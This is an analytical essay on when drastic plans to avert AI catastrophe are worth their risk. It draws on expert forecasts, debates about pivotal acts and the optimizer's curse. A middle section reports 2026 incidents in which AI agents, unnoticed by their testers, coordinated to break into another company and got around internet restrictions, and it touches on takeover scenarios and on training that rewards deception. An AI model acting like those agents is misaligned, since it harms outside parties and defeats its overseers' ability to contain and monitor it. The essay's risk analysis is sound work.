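| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
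| Institute's panel, 2026 | The same, if progress up to 2030 is slow | Experts 2% |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | The same, if progress up to 2030 is rapid | Experts 10% |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | AI causes an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| AI Impacts, asked in December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers 10% |

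The panel's experts think an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2050 is more likely than not, but they give at most a 5% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, set its threshold for catastrophe between these two, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its respondents judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites this survey, but a million deaths would be roughly one person in 8,000. Each of these figures can be used as 1 − p in the calculation only if it refers to the event the gamble is supposed to prevent.

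The last row of the table comes closest to that event. AI Impacts, a group that regularly surveys AI researchers, found in 2023 that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similar. The group's next survey appeared in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

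Including disempowerment makes a real difference. One reason tournament participants gave for thinking extinction unlikely was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. This is a good reason to expect more than 5,000 people to survive, but it doesn't suggest that the survivors would hold any power.

The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The wording of questions also had a large effect on the answers. Respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't see an even chance that every occupation would be automated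 until 2098, and the reason for the 56-year gap isn't clear.

In a separate survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement suspected that the experts' numbers had the same problem. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said that experts mostly had settled views and would be less affected. The problem matters less for somebody deciding whether to gamble. Whether the true risk is 5% or one in several million, success is at least 95% likely without the gamble, so taking it is a terrible idea.

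AI systems are not much help as a second opinion on the survey. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got about 10%, but warns that the answers probably reflect published polls in the models' training data, which would mean they aren't independent of the researchers' estimates.

### Testing a prediction about managers

We can't tell from forecasters' records whom to believe about extinction, but some pessimistic arguments include claims that we can check sooner. In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that if a researcher at an AI company found signs that a system might be planning to deceive its makers, the managers would ask what they could do and learn that there was no known remedy. They would then decide not to shut the project down, because the evidence was uncertain and rivals were close behind. He also thought that fear doesn't make people much more reasonable.

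In July 2026 the companies got a much clearer warning. During a test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in, and hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

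OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

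These events count against the prediction, but less than they first seem to. The managers in Yudkowsky's scenario had only an ambiguous warning, while OpenAI's had a break-in at another company to explain. GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to his scenario, because the warning came from OpenAI's own tests, and the company still held the model back. But shelving a release is a smaller step than shutting down a project, and within about seven weeks of the attack becoming known, OpenAI had resumed its largest run and begun releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Yudkowsky also expected that if the more careful companies did stop, a less careful one would cause the disaster a year or so later, which a few weeks of pauses can't test.

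The attack supports a different part of the pessimists' case, that developers will fail to contain their systems and may not notice. But it was also a serious warning that killed nobody. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected such warnings to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release because the models were already out.

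There is some sign that the alarm has lasted. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Their employers may not act on that preference.

How far these events should move somebody who started at 2% depends on how much more likely they would be in a situation that is going to end well than in one that isn't. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, and the gamble breaks even at odds of 1 to 10, so the events would have to be about five times as likely in the first kind of situation to change the verdict. If the pauses are three times as likely there, but the attack and the failure to notice it are only half as likely, the odds are multiplied by 1.5. That raises p from 2% to about 3%, and the gamble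 still gains 3.4 percentage points. These factors are guesses, but anyone who thinks the events of 2026 are enough to reverse the verdict has to argue for a factor of five, and brief pauses after a public scandal don't seem like strong enough evidence for that. A pause that lasted for years while competitors also held back would be stronger evidence.

### The estimates and the break-even point

Estimates do fall on both sides of the break-even point. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports tournament estimates of extinction risk from 0.1% to 100%, and answers as high as 100% in the December 2024 survey. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. If p is the chance of avoiding what these people were asked about, some of them should accept the gamble and others should be horrified by it.

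The two camps are very unequal in size, however. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and three quarters at 25% or less. A researcher has to put it above 90.9% to favour the gamble. The average across three versions of the question was 18.2%, with 51% of researchers giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. At most about 14% of them can have put the risk above 90.9%, since a larger share would have raised the average above 18.2% even if everyone else had given the lowest answer these figures allow. The real share is probably much smaller.

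Even most people known for their alarm give estimates at which the gamble would lower the chance of success. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from researchers who have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams's figure were the whole risk, p would be 30% and the gamble would lower the chance of success by 11.5 points. At Irving's 50%, the drop would be 22.5 points.

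The pessimist could still be right, since the majority has no record on extinction either, but the pessimist needs to be very sure that the majority is mistaken. The gain from the gamble depends on the average value of p, so the mean of the researchers' answers is more useful here than the median. Their mean risk of 18.3% gives an average p of 81.7%. If a pessimist's own argument gives a p of 2%, but they see a 9% chance that the researchers' average is the better guide, their overall p is about 9.2%, which is just high enough to make the gamble a bad one.

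A pessimist could answer that the 2% already allows for other people's opinions, so adding them again would count the same doubt twice. They could also answer that most respondents spent a few minutes on a question the pessimist has studied for years, which is probably true of many. The superforecasters spent much longer and were more optimistic, but they were also the worst at predicting AI progress. It would be reasonable to give all these groups much less weight than their numbers would warrant, but giving them less than 9% is harder to justify, because there is little evidence about whose long-range forecasts are better.

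A better reply is that, as one of Hanania's readers points out, optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, their estimates are no argument against restricting it. The estimates can still be used for p if the assumed action would happen without the gamble. But if the forecasters are counting on the gamble itself, or on something only its supporters would do, p should be lower than their estimates imply.

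The size of the two camps also depends on the plan. If the chance of wrecking a good situation fell from 50% to 5%, the same as the chance of rescuing a bad one, the break-even point would be 50%. Williams should then accept the gamble, and Irving should be indifferent. If the chance of wrecking a good situation were only 0.5%, the break-even point would be 90.9%, and even a researcher with the median estimate, a 90% chance that things turn out well, should narrowly accept.

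## Counting the chances of success a risky plan could destroy

The damage chance, d, is easy to underestimate because people can check a plan only against the ways of succeeding they know about. Although Yudkowsky thinks there is almost no chance of success left to lose, he makes one of the best arguments for worrying about this.

### Why Yudkowsky rejects desperate schemes

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought humanity's chance of survival was so small that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people who share his outlook aim to "die with dignity", which he defined as raising humanity's log odds of survival, so that they would still have a goal they could reach.

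This belief can seem to justify gambling. In the essay, an imaginary questioner has a scheme for saving the world and knows of strong arguments that it won't work. The questioner reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway, so one might as well act as if they are wrong. This amounts to setting p at exactly zero. The damage chance then drops out of the calculation, and any rescue chance justifies the scheme.

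Yudkowsky's main reply is that the worlds in which humanity survives probably don't look like that. He thinks that in most of them, people faced how bad their position was and kept trying to improve it until something turned out to be easier than expected, and they still had the resources and sanity to take advantage of it. He expects lucky breaks to be rare, and the particular break a schemer is counting on to be much less likely still. On this view p is tiny but not zero, and most of it comes from routes to success that the person judging the plan has not thought of or has wrongly ruled out.

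He also warns that people don't stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who assumes an unpleasant fact is false, because otherwise they are doomed, will do the same with the next one, usually without keeping count. He says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose a plan would rescue every failing situation if all its assumptions were true, but would wreck half of all good situations whether or not they were true. Suppose also that each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true.

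| Number of assumptions | Rescue chance r | Break-even point | Gain in points if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37.5% | +28.4 |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | +7.8 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.1% | +1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.6% | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | −0.8 |

The fourth assumption makes the plan harmful even for somebody who gives success only a 2% chance. The plan can lead to a rescue only if every assumption holds, but it can do damage even if none of them do.

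Yudkowsky adds that desperate schemes are usually harmful in practice. He says the people who invent them tend to dismiss counterarguments by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and that their schemes draw resources away from more realistic work. He gives no cases to show how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible, since people who believe there is nothing left to damage have no reason to check whether their schemes do harm.

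Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to lying. The questioner suggests attracting supporters and money by exaggerating how much hope there is. Yudkowsky answers that the lie would do its harm exactly when a real opportunity appeared, because the liars would then need other people to believe them and work with them, and nobody would have reason to.

One reader of the essay proposed using mass propaganda to halt computer chip production and buy a few years, while admitting that the odds were low. Yudkowsky summarized this as doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway, and he advised the reader not to damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for signs of hope. When another reader asked about "Hail Mary" plans (last-minute long shots), he replied that he would be more cheerful about ones that didn't also destroy the futures that still had hope.

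However, his conclusion doesn't follow from his forecast alone. If p is 0.1%, the running gamble would add 4.9 percentage points. A plan that wrecks half of all good situations is then worth trying unless its rescue chance is below about one in 2,000. Yudkowsky can refuse because he is also pessimistic about clever plans. He thinks a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in real life. Someone who shared his forecast but had more faith in their own plan would reach the opposite conclusion.

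### Knowing which cards can win

Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the grim forecast for the sake of argument but found the slogan depressing. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. The player does better to identify the cards that could still win the game, called "outs", and play as if one of them will turn up.

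This is good advice for a card player. Suppose 2 of the 40 cards left in the deck would win the game, and the player is certain to lose unless they draw one next turn. They have a 5% chance, and they lose nothing by sacrificing everything else to make sure that drawing either card wins. They know this because they know what is in the deck.

Readers of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* on LessWrong objected that nobody knows which outs, or chances of success, the world has. A plan that looks like an out may not be one, and the known outs may be a small share of those that exist. A person could therefore ruin many outs they had never noticed while feeling that they were playing correctly. They could make this mistake just by forgetting to ask whether anyone else might someday find an approach they had missed.

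Another reader pointed out that one out may be that the next few turns will be less devastating than the player expects. If so, ordinary good play is better than almost any desperate strategy. This matters a lot for AI because a flaw in the argument for doom would be an out of this kind, and people could benefit from it without doing anything clever.

Missing a route to success makes both p and d look too low. Suppose somebody knows of routes worth 2% in total and finds that a plan would close off a tenth of that. With a rescue chance of 5%, the plan seems to gain 4.7 points. But suppose that routes they haven't noticed are worth another 10%, and that the plan would close off 60% of that, since nobody designed it to spare them. Then p is 12%, d is about 52%, and the plan loses 1.8 points. If they corrected only one estimate, the plan would still seem to gain 3.2 points (correcting p) or 3.9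 points (correcting d).

Disruption helps only if the new odds are better than the old ones, and whoever proposes it has to give some reason to think they would be. Unforeseen effects can be good as well as bad, but that alone doesn't justify disruption, even for somebody who is losing. Consider a plan that only redraws the outcome at the same odds. If p is 2%, the plan turns 2% of the failures into successes and 98% of the successes into failures. Each of these comes to 1.96 percentage points, so the net gain is zero.

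Ladish agreed that people shouldn't bet on a comfortable improbability, and said that somebody with no outs should look for some instead of settling for the closest thing available. He didn't know of any outs himself. He also distinguished assuming something because it is comforting from working on something that must go right for anyone to survive. A person can reasonably do the latter even if the other things survival requires are unlikely to happen. This seems right, because such work rarely harms anyone else's efforts.

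He said that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that nobody should take his slogan as permission to carry out a bad plan. He was more worried that people weren't trying to come up with good ones. A leading researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation. One reader answered that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so the slogan could do harm overall even if it inspired many good plans and only a few bad ones.

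Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Incompetence limits a plan's direct damage, but it also lowers the rescue chance, and a bungled plan can frighten people and discredit a cause about as much as a competent one. The break-even point depends on the ratio of r to d, so it isn't clear that incompetence makes such plans less bad on balance.

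One reader compared the work they found most promising to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. Such work could help with many possible ways of succeeding, without being aimed at any particular one, and it is unlikely to ruin any of them.

### Succeeding without much dignity

Others have tried to describe routes to success that a pessimist might be missing. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity might succeed even if it did not respond well to the danger. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%, even if the groups working on the problem hardly grew further and discovered nothing very surprising.

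His account starts with AI systems roughly as capable as people, which might be easy to make safe. Companies could train some systems to look for faults in others, or test them intensively for ordinary reasons such as fear of lawsuits. If this worked, safe systems would greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The safe ones could then help find a general method for keeping more advanced AI safe, or help repair the security holes that a dangerous system would use. They might also demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade governments to act.

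Karnofsky grants that this is vague and that many people will find it wishful. He argues more broadly that most successful human projects, including the eradication of smallpox, look like disasters from close up. For example, a bed net full of holes doesn't mean that someone has caught malaria. He also thinks that each of the main arguments for doom is more likely wrong than right. One of his reasons for hope has since weakened. In early 2023 the most capable models had received very little reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results and can also reward it for deceiving its supervisors. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more.

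At p = 10%, the running gamble loses half a point. Karnofsky would presumably put p higher, since his 10% is a minimum for a future in which people make little further effort. But his figure covers only AI takeover, and he mentions other risks.

Karnofsky's view also affects d. People who think only a miracle can help have little to protect except time and the brilliant researchers who might produce one. He thinks security research, clear communication, a good reputation with regulators and even weak safety standards all improve the odds. If so, a drastic plan could damage many more things.

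### Assuming that effort matters

Yudkowsky's warning against convenient assumptions has at least one reasonable exception, which Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI defended in a talk in London on 20 May 2023. His slides, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, describe three kinds of scenario. In a "bumper" scenario, we will be fine whatever we do, like a child bowling with bumpers along the gutters. In a "waterfall" scenario, we are doomed whatever we do. In a "tightrope" scenario, the outcome depends on how carefully we act. Garfinkel advised people working to reduce the risk to "condition" mostly on being on the tightrope, which means planning as if they knew they were.

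Alexander Saeri (2023), in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, a write-up that Garfinkel checked quickly, adds that this holds even if a tightrope scenario is unlikely, because actions change the outcome only in that kind of scenario. The advice assumes only that effort matters, not that any particular scheme will work. It is a sensible way to choose between research projects, because a project that achieves nothing in the other scenarios also does no harm in them.

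A gamble is different, because the bumper scenarios are safe only under ordinary actions, and a drastic plan can ruin them. Suppose someone assigns a 10% probability to the tightrope, 30% to the bumpers and 60% to the waterfall. A plan would raise the chance of success on the tightrope from 30% to 50%, but would also ruin one bumper scenario in ten. This looks like a gain of 20 points if we consider only the tightrope. Over all three scenarios, the plan gains 2 points on the tightrope and loses 3 on the bumpers, so it lowers the overall chance of success by one point.

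It is also hard to tell when one is heading for catastrophe. Garfinkel began the talk with a prediction that Bertrand Russell made in 1951. Russell expected that by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under one government with a monopoly on major weapons, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". None of the three happened. Anyone who judged a plan in 1951 only by how it affected the chances of a world government would have ignored the path the world actually took. Russell's failed prediction shows that a very able person can overlook the outcome that ends up happening, though it doesn't show that the next prediction will fail too.

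### How a plan does its damage

Garfinkel lists general ways to reduce the risk, such as buying time, easing competition, speeding up the introduction of protections, and helping institutions make wiser decisions. A gamble causes damage when it does the reverse. The most obvious damage comes from diverting resources. If a plan takes a fifth of the people and money from other efforts, and the chance of success falls in proportion, this alone makes d 20%. That is probably too high for a well-funded field, where the last fifth of resources adds less than the first.

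Lost trust and frightened rivals can reduce the chances of success even more. Critch discussed both in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), which criticizes the idea that the first company to build safe and very powerful AI should use it to shut down everyone else's projects by force. People in his circles call this a pivotal act. Critch argued that intending one does harm even if the company never gets the chance to carry it out.

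A company with such a plan has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. These people will find it hard to cooperate with other organizations in good faith, and as the company grows they will start to distrust each other. If they ever obtain a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody stops them. Employees leave and talk about the plan, so rival companies learn that they may be attacked. Those rivals then have a reason to hurry and take more risks, because whoever finishes first can impose their plan on the others.

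The intention to act therefore does damage in many situations where the act would never have happened. Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of ever being able to act, and acting would rescue half of the failing situations, so the plan rescues 5% of them. If the suspicion it arouses ruins 20% of the good situations, the plan breaks even when the chance of a good situation without it is 5/25, or 20%, even if the act itself would do no harm.

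A plan can also close off later options. Critch thinks AI companies will probably develop AI with surprising abilities well before they build anything powerful enough for a pivotal act. They could demonstrate these abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and who could then help bring in regulation. But outsiders would be less likely to trust a company they suspected of planning to attack its competitors, so the plan could ruin an option the planners had dismissed.

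A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* replied that supporters of pivotal acts aren't overlooking this alternative but are much more pessimistic about persuading governments and international bodies, and that saying humanity should do something is not a plan. So the disagreement comes back to p. If persuasion has no chance of working, making it impossible loses nothing. It was easier to believe persuasion had no chance in 2022 than it is now that the American government has suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. But one restriction is far from effective control, and someone could still reasonably give persuasion a low chance.

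Critch agreed that humanity should be able to shut down an AI system that has escaped control, but not that AI companies should be the ones preparing to do it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that many states and companies could each carry out part of a large change, such as creating a worldwide system for detecting and disabling rogue AI. He argued that this piecemeal approach would cause less alarm and carry less risk than having one organization change everything at once.

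Yudkowsky, who had written about using AI to destroy all the specialized chips that AI runs on, was not persuaded. He asked who would run such a system, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said that plans sound less frightening when they are vague, and that he had chosen a blunt example on purpose. His challenge is fair, because although sharing a plan among many organizations probably reduces the damage, the plan can still destroy trust if it depends on coercing the countries that refuse. Anyone comparing the two approaches should estimate d for the shared plan as well.

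### When the damage falls where the hope is

In several of these examples, the plan does most of its harm in cases that would otherwise have gone well. Multiplying the average p by the average d then understates the harm, and this error can reverse the answer even if the forecast has already been corrected for model uncertainty.

Suppose the person is 80% confident in a model that gives p = 2%, and thinks p is 40% if the model is wrong. The plan has a 5% rescue chance either way. If the model is right, there is little cooperation or trust for the plan to spoil, and d is 20%. If the model is wrong, it is because developers and governments are handling the problem better than it assumes. The plan would disrupt their work, and d is 80%.

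The average p is 9.6% and the average d is 32%. Putting these averages into the formula gives

0.904 × 5% − 0.096 × 32% = 4.52% − 3.07%

which is a gain of about 1.4 points. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart. Out of 1,000 situations like this one, they come out as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Successes without the plan | 16 | 80 | 96 |
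| Successes the plan wrecks | 3.2 | 64 | 67.2 |
| Failures the plan rescues | 39.2 | 6 | 45.2 |
| Change in successes | +36 | −58 | −22 |

The plan lowers the chance of success by 2.2 points. It destroys 67.2 of the 96 successes, or 70%. The correct value of d is 70%, because d applies only to situations that would have succeeded without the plan. The 32% is an average over all situations, most of which would have failed anyway. With d at 70%, the break-even point is 6.7%, below the average p of 9.6%.

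This person is 80% sure of being in a situation where the plan helps, but should still refuse it, because the plan gains 4.5 points if the model is right and loses 29 if it is wrong. About a 13% chance that the model is wrong is enough to make the plan a bad one, compared with 19% when d was 50% in both cases.

A better way to estimate d is to imagine that humanity has come through safely without the plan, ask how that most likely happened, and then ask whether it could still have happened with the plan under way. If humanity most likely came through because rival companies agreed to slow down, or because governments believed a warning, a plan that damages trust could easily have prevented that.

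The link can also run the other way. If things went well because powerful AI turned out to be easy to control, a drastic plan might do little harm to that success. If d is 80% when the model is right and only 20% when it is wrong, the plan destroys 28.8 successes per 1,000 and gains 1.6 points. The right decision can therefore depend on whether success would come from cooperation or from AI being easy to control.

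## Correcting the promised benefit of the plan that looks best

Even with good estimates of p and d, the decision depends on the rescue chance, r. People consider several plans and propose the one that looks best. This makes its estimated benefit too high on average, even if they judged every plan fairly.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed how large it can be. They distinguish an option's estimated value from its true value, which is what an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. A company might pay $50,000 for the estimate when finding the true value would cost millions. Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each option's errors average out to zero.

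Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The gap grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

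Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this applies beyond the example. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average. The person chose the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the best option's, while its true value is no higher. So on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

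The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. For three options truly worth −1, 0 and 1, the paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the simulation and raised this to 0.54. If the options are two apart instead of one, the corrected figure is 0.21, up from 0.05, even though the person picks the best option 92% of the time.

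Considering only one plan doesn't avoid the problem, because not acting is also an option. Suppose a plan is truly worth zero, its estimate has the same size of error, and a person accepts it only if it looks better than not acting. They accept it half the time, and when they do, it looks worth 0.8 on average.

Disappointment is smaller when the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each as likely to look too good as too bad. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks too good. If the errors always match, the chance is 50%, and the winner's estimate is right on average. Plans for surviving advanced AI probably share errors, since many rest on the same guesses about how companies and governments will behave. But shared errors help only someone who has to choose one of the plans. In the two-option example,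 someone free to refuse both will act when both look good and refuse when both look bad, so they will be disappointed every time they act.

### Moving an estimate towards the typical plan

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. This is shrinkage, and the earlier expectation is called a prior. When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the formula is

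corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × typical value

where the weight w is

w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values among similar plans, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimates. If the plans differ a lot and the estimates are accurate, w is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the estimate. If the plans are much alike and the estimates are poor, w is close to 0 and the plan is probably about as good as a typical one.

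Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea with beer ratings in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The review site BeerAdvocate ranked each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews would therefore score only 3.97, while one with a hundred would score 4.88.

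The same correction can reverse a choice between plans. Suppose we measure a plan's value by the percentage points it adds to the chance of success, and that similar plans have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A steady plan looks worth +2, with an error of 1. Its weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, so its corrected value is 1.6. A bold plan looks worth +6, with an error of 8. Its weight is 4/(4 + 64), or about 6%, so its corrected value is 0.35. On this evidence, the bold plan is less than a quarter as good as the steady one, although it looked three times as good before the correction.

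The blogger titotal simulated a larger version in *The best cause will disappoint you*, comparing 15 charity programmes that had fairly reliable estimates with 15 speculative ones whose errors were four times as large. The true benefits came from the same distribution in both groups. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative programme 93% of the time, and about 70% of the choices between the best-looking programme of each type were wrong. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives. After shrinkage, a speculative programme had to look four times as good as a reliable one to rank equally, and the choice was right about 75% of the time.

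The simulation gave speculative plans the same true benefits as the other plans, so it doesn't show that speculative plans are worse. They lost because their estimates were such weak evidence of which of them were good.

### Why pessimists are especially exposed

The rescue chance of 5% in the running example could easily result from selection. Suppose a pessimist compares ten plans that each actually rescue 1% of failing situations, and the estimates of r have an error of 2.6 percentage points. The best-looking plan will seem to have a rescue chance of 1 + 1.54 × 2.6, or about 5%. The gain of 3.9 points at p = 2% would then be an illusion.

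Normally the chance of damage would rule out some of these plans. When p seems close to zero, though, damage hardly counts, so any plan with some estimated chance of working passes the test, and the plans are ranked by r alone. The estimate of r usually has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has tried the plan.

If p really is zero, the pessimist can at worst pick a useless plan over a useful one. If p is a little higher than they think, the plan they pick can do harm. For example, if p is 4%, a plan with a 1% chance of rescue and a 50% chance of damage lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about one percentage point.

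Suppose this is typical, so that drastic plans are worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that estimates of their value have an error of 2. The weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the corrected value is

0.2 × estimate − 0.8

A plan that looks worth nothing is then worth −0.8, and one that looks worth +2 is worth −0.4. A plan has to look worth +4 to break even. About a third of these plans will look better than doing nothing, but only about one in 80 will look worth +4 or more. Someone who accepts every plan that looks better than doing nothing will expect an average gain of about 1.5 points per plan but will lose an average of 0.5.

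These figures make the pessimist's case look better than it is, because they assume unbiased estimates of the whole gain. A person who has set p to zero has left out the damage, so their estimates will be too high even before they choose among plans. Yudkowsky's view that a plan which seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none amounts to an extreme version of this correction.

### Whose idea of a typical plan?

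The formula needs a typical value and a spread, and neither has an agreed source. Christian Smith, who was responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his time there, makes this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He thinks shrinkage may work very well for an organization that has recorded many of its estimates and later measured the results. No such records exist for most philanthropic decisions, and nobody has had the chance to collect them for novel causes.

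He calls the usual way around this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has. For instance, people who lack data for a prior may treat every possibility as equally likely. That works well for somebody who knows a friend is in a café one block away but not in which direction, but badly for somebody guessing how a triple dose of a vitamin will affect people when researchers have tested only a single dose. When he estimated the odds that anyone would emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime, he started at one in 10,000, moved to one in 100 and settled on one in 1,000. He doubts that a calculation should treat a number like that like the odds of a coin toss.

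The choice of prior can matter. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's GiveWell essay, considered an estimate that some charities could save a life for $100. He assumed that this was among the best 5% of results and asked what a typical charity of the same kind would achieve. If the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If they differed by a factor of 10,000, it would take about $4,500. He thought this was the main reason that GiveWell and another charity adviser, Giving What We Can, recommended different charities.

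Karnofsky agreed that a prior is hard to justify formally, but he thought people should still use one. He argued that somebody who claims to have no expectations, and therefore takes a rough estimate literally, is ignoring what they know about how their own past actions turned out. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others criticize it, since a formula that includes only what he could name might be less accurate. Christian Smith found this odd, arguing that anyone who can describe their prior can put it into the formula, and that otherwise they are using ordinary good judgement and shouldn't call it a Bayesian adjustment.

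He seems right about the label, but refusing to choose a prior doesn't avoid the problem. Taking the bold plan's +6 at face value gives the same answer as adopting a strange prior, in which bold plans differ so enormously in value that w is close to 1.

The table shows which priors would change the decision by giving the bold plan's corrected value under different beliefs about bold plans in general. The steady plan's value stays at 1.6.

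| Standard deviation of true values among bold plans | Corrected value if a typical bold plan is worth 0 | Corrected value if a typical bold plan is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

The bold plan beats the steady one if the standard deviation of bold plans' values is above 4.8 when a typical bold plan is worth 0, or above about 6.2 when a typical one is worth −1. So two people who disagree about the prior can focus mostly on whether bold plans really differ by that much.

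A defender of the bold plan can reasonably argue that the true effects of bold plans also vary more, because drastic action has larger effects than cautious action. titotal points out that the weight an estimate deserves depends on the ratio of error to true spread. If one group of plans has errors twice as large as another, but its true effects also vary twice as much, estimates for both groups deserve the same weight. However, this defense also implies that many bold plans are disastrous. If their true effects have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 8 points, about one bold plan in six would lower the chance of success by more than eight points.

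Sometimes the estimates themselves contain information about the prior. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends two remedies. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis infers the prior's spread from the whole group of options, and the parametric bootstrap uses simulated data to measure how much selection inflates the result. In *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026), he recalls that he and two colleagues studied both in a 2007 paper, independently of Smith and Winkler.

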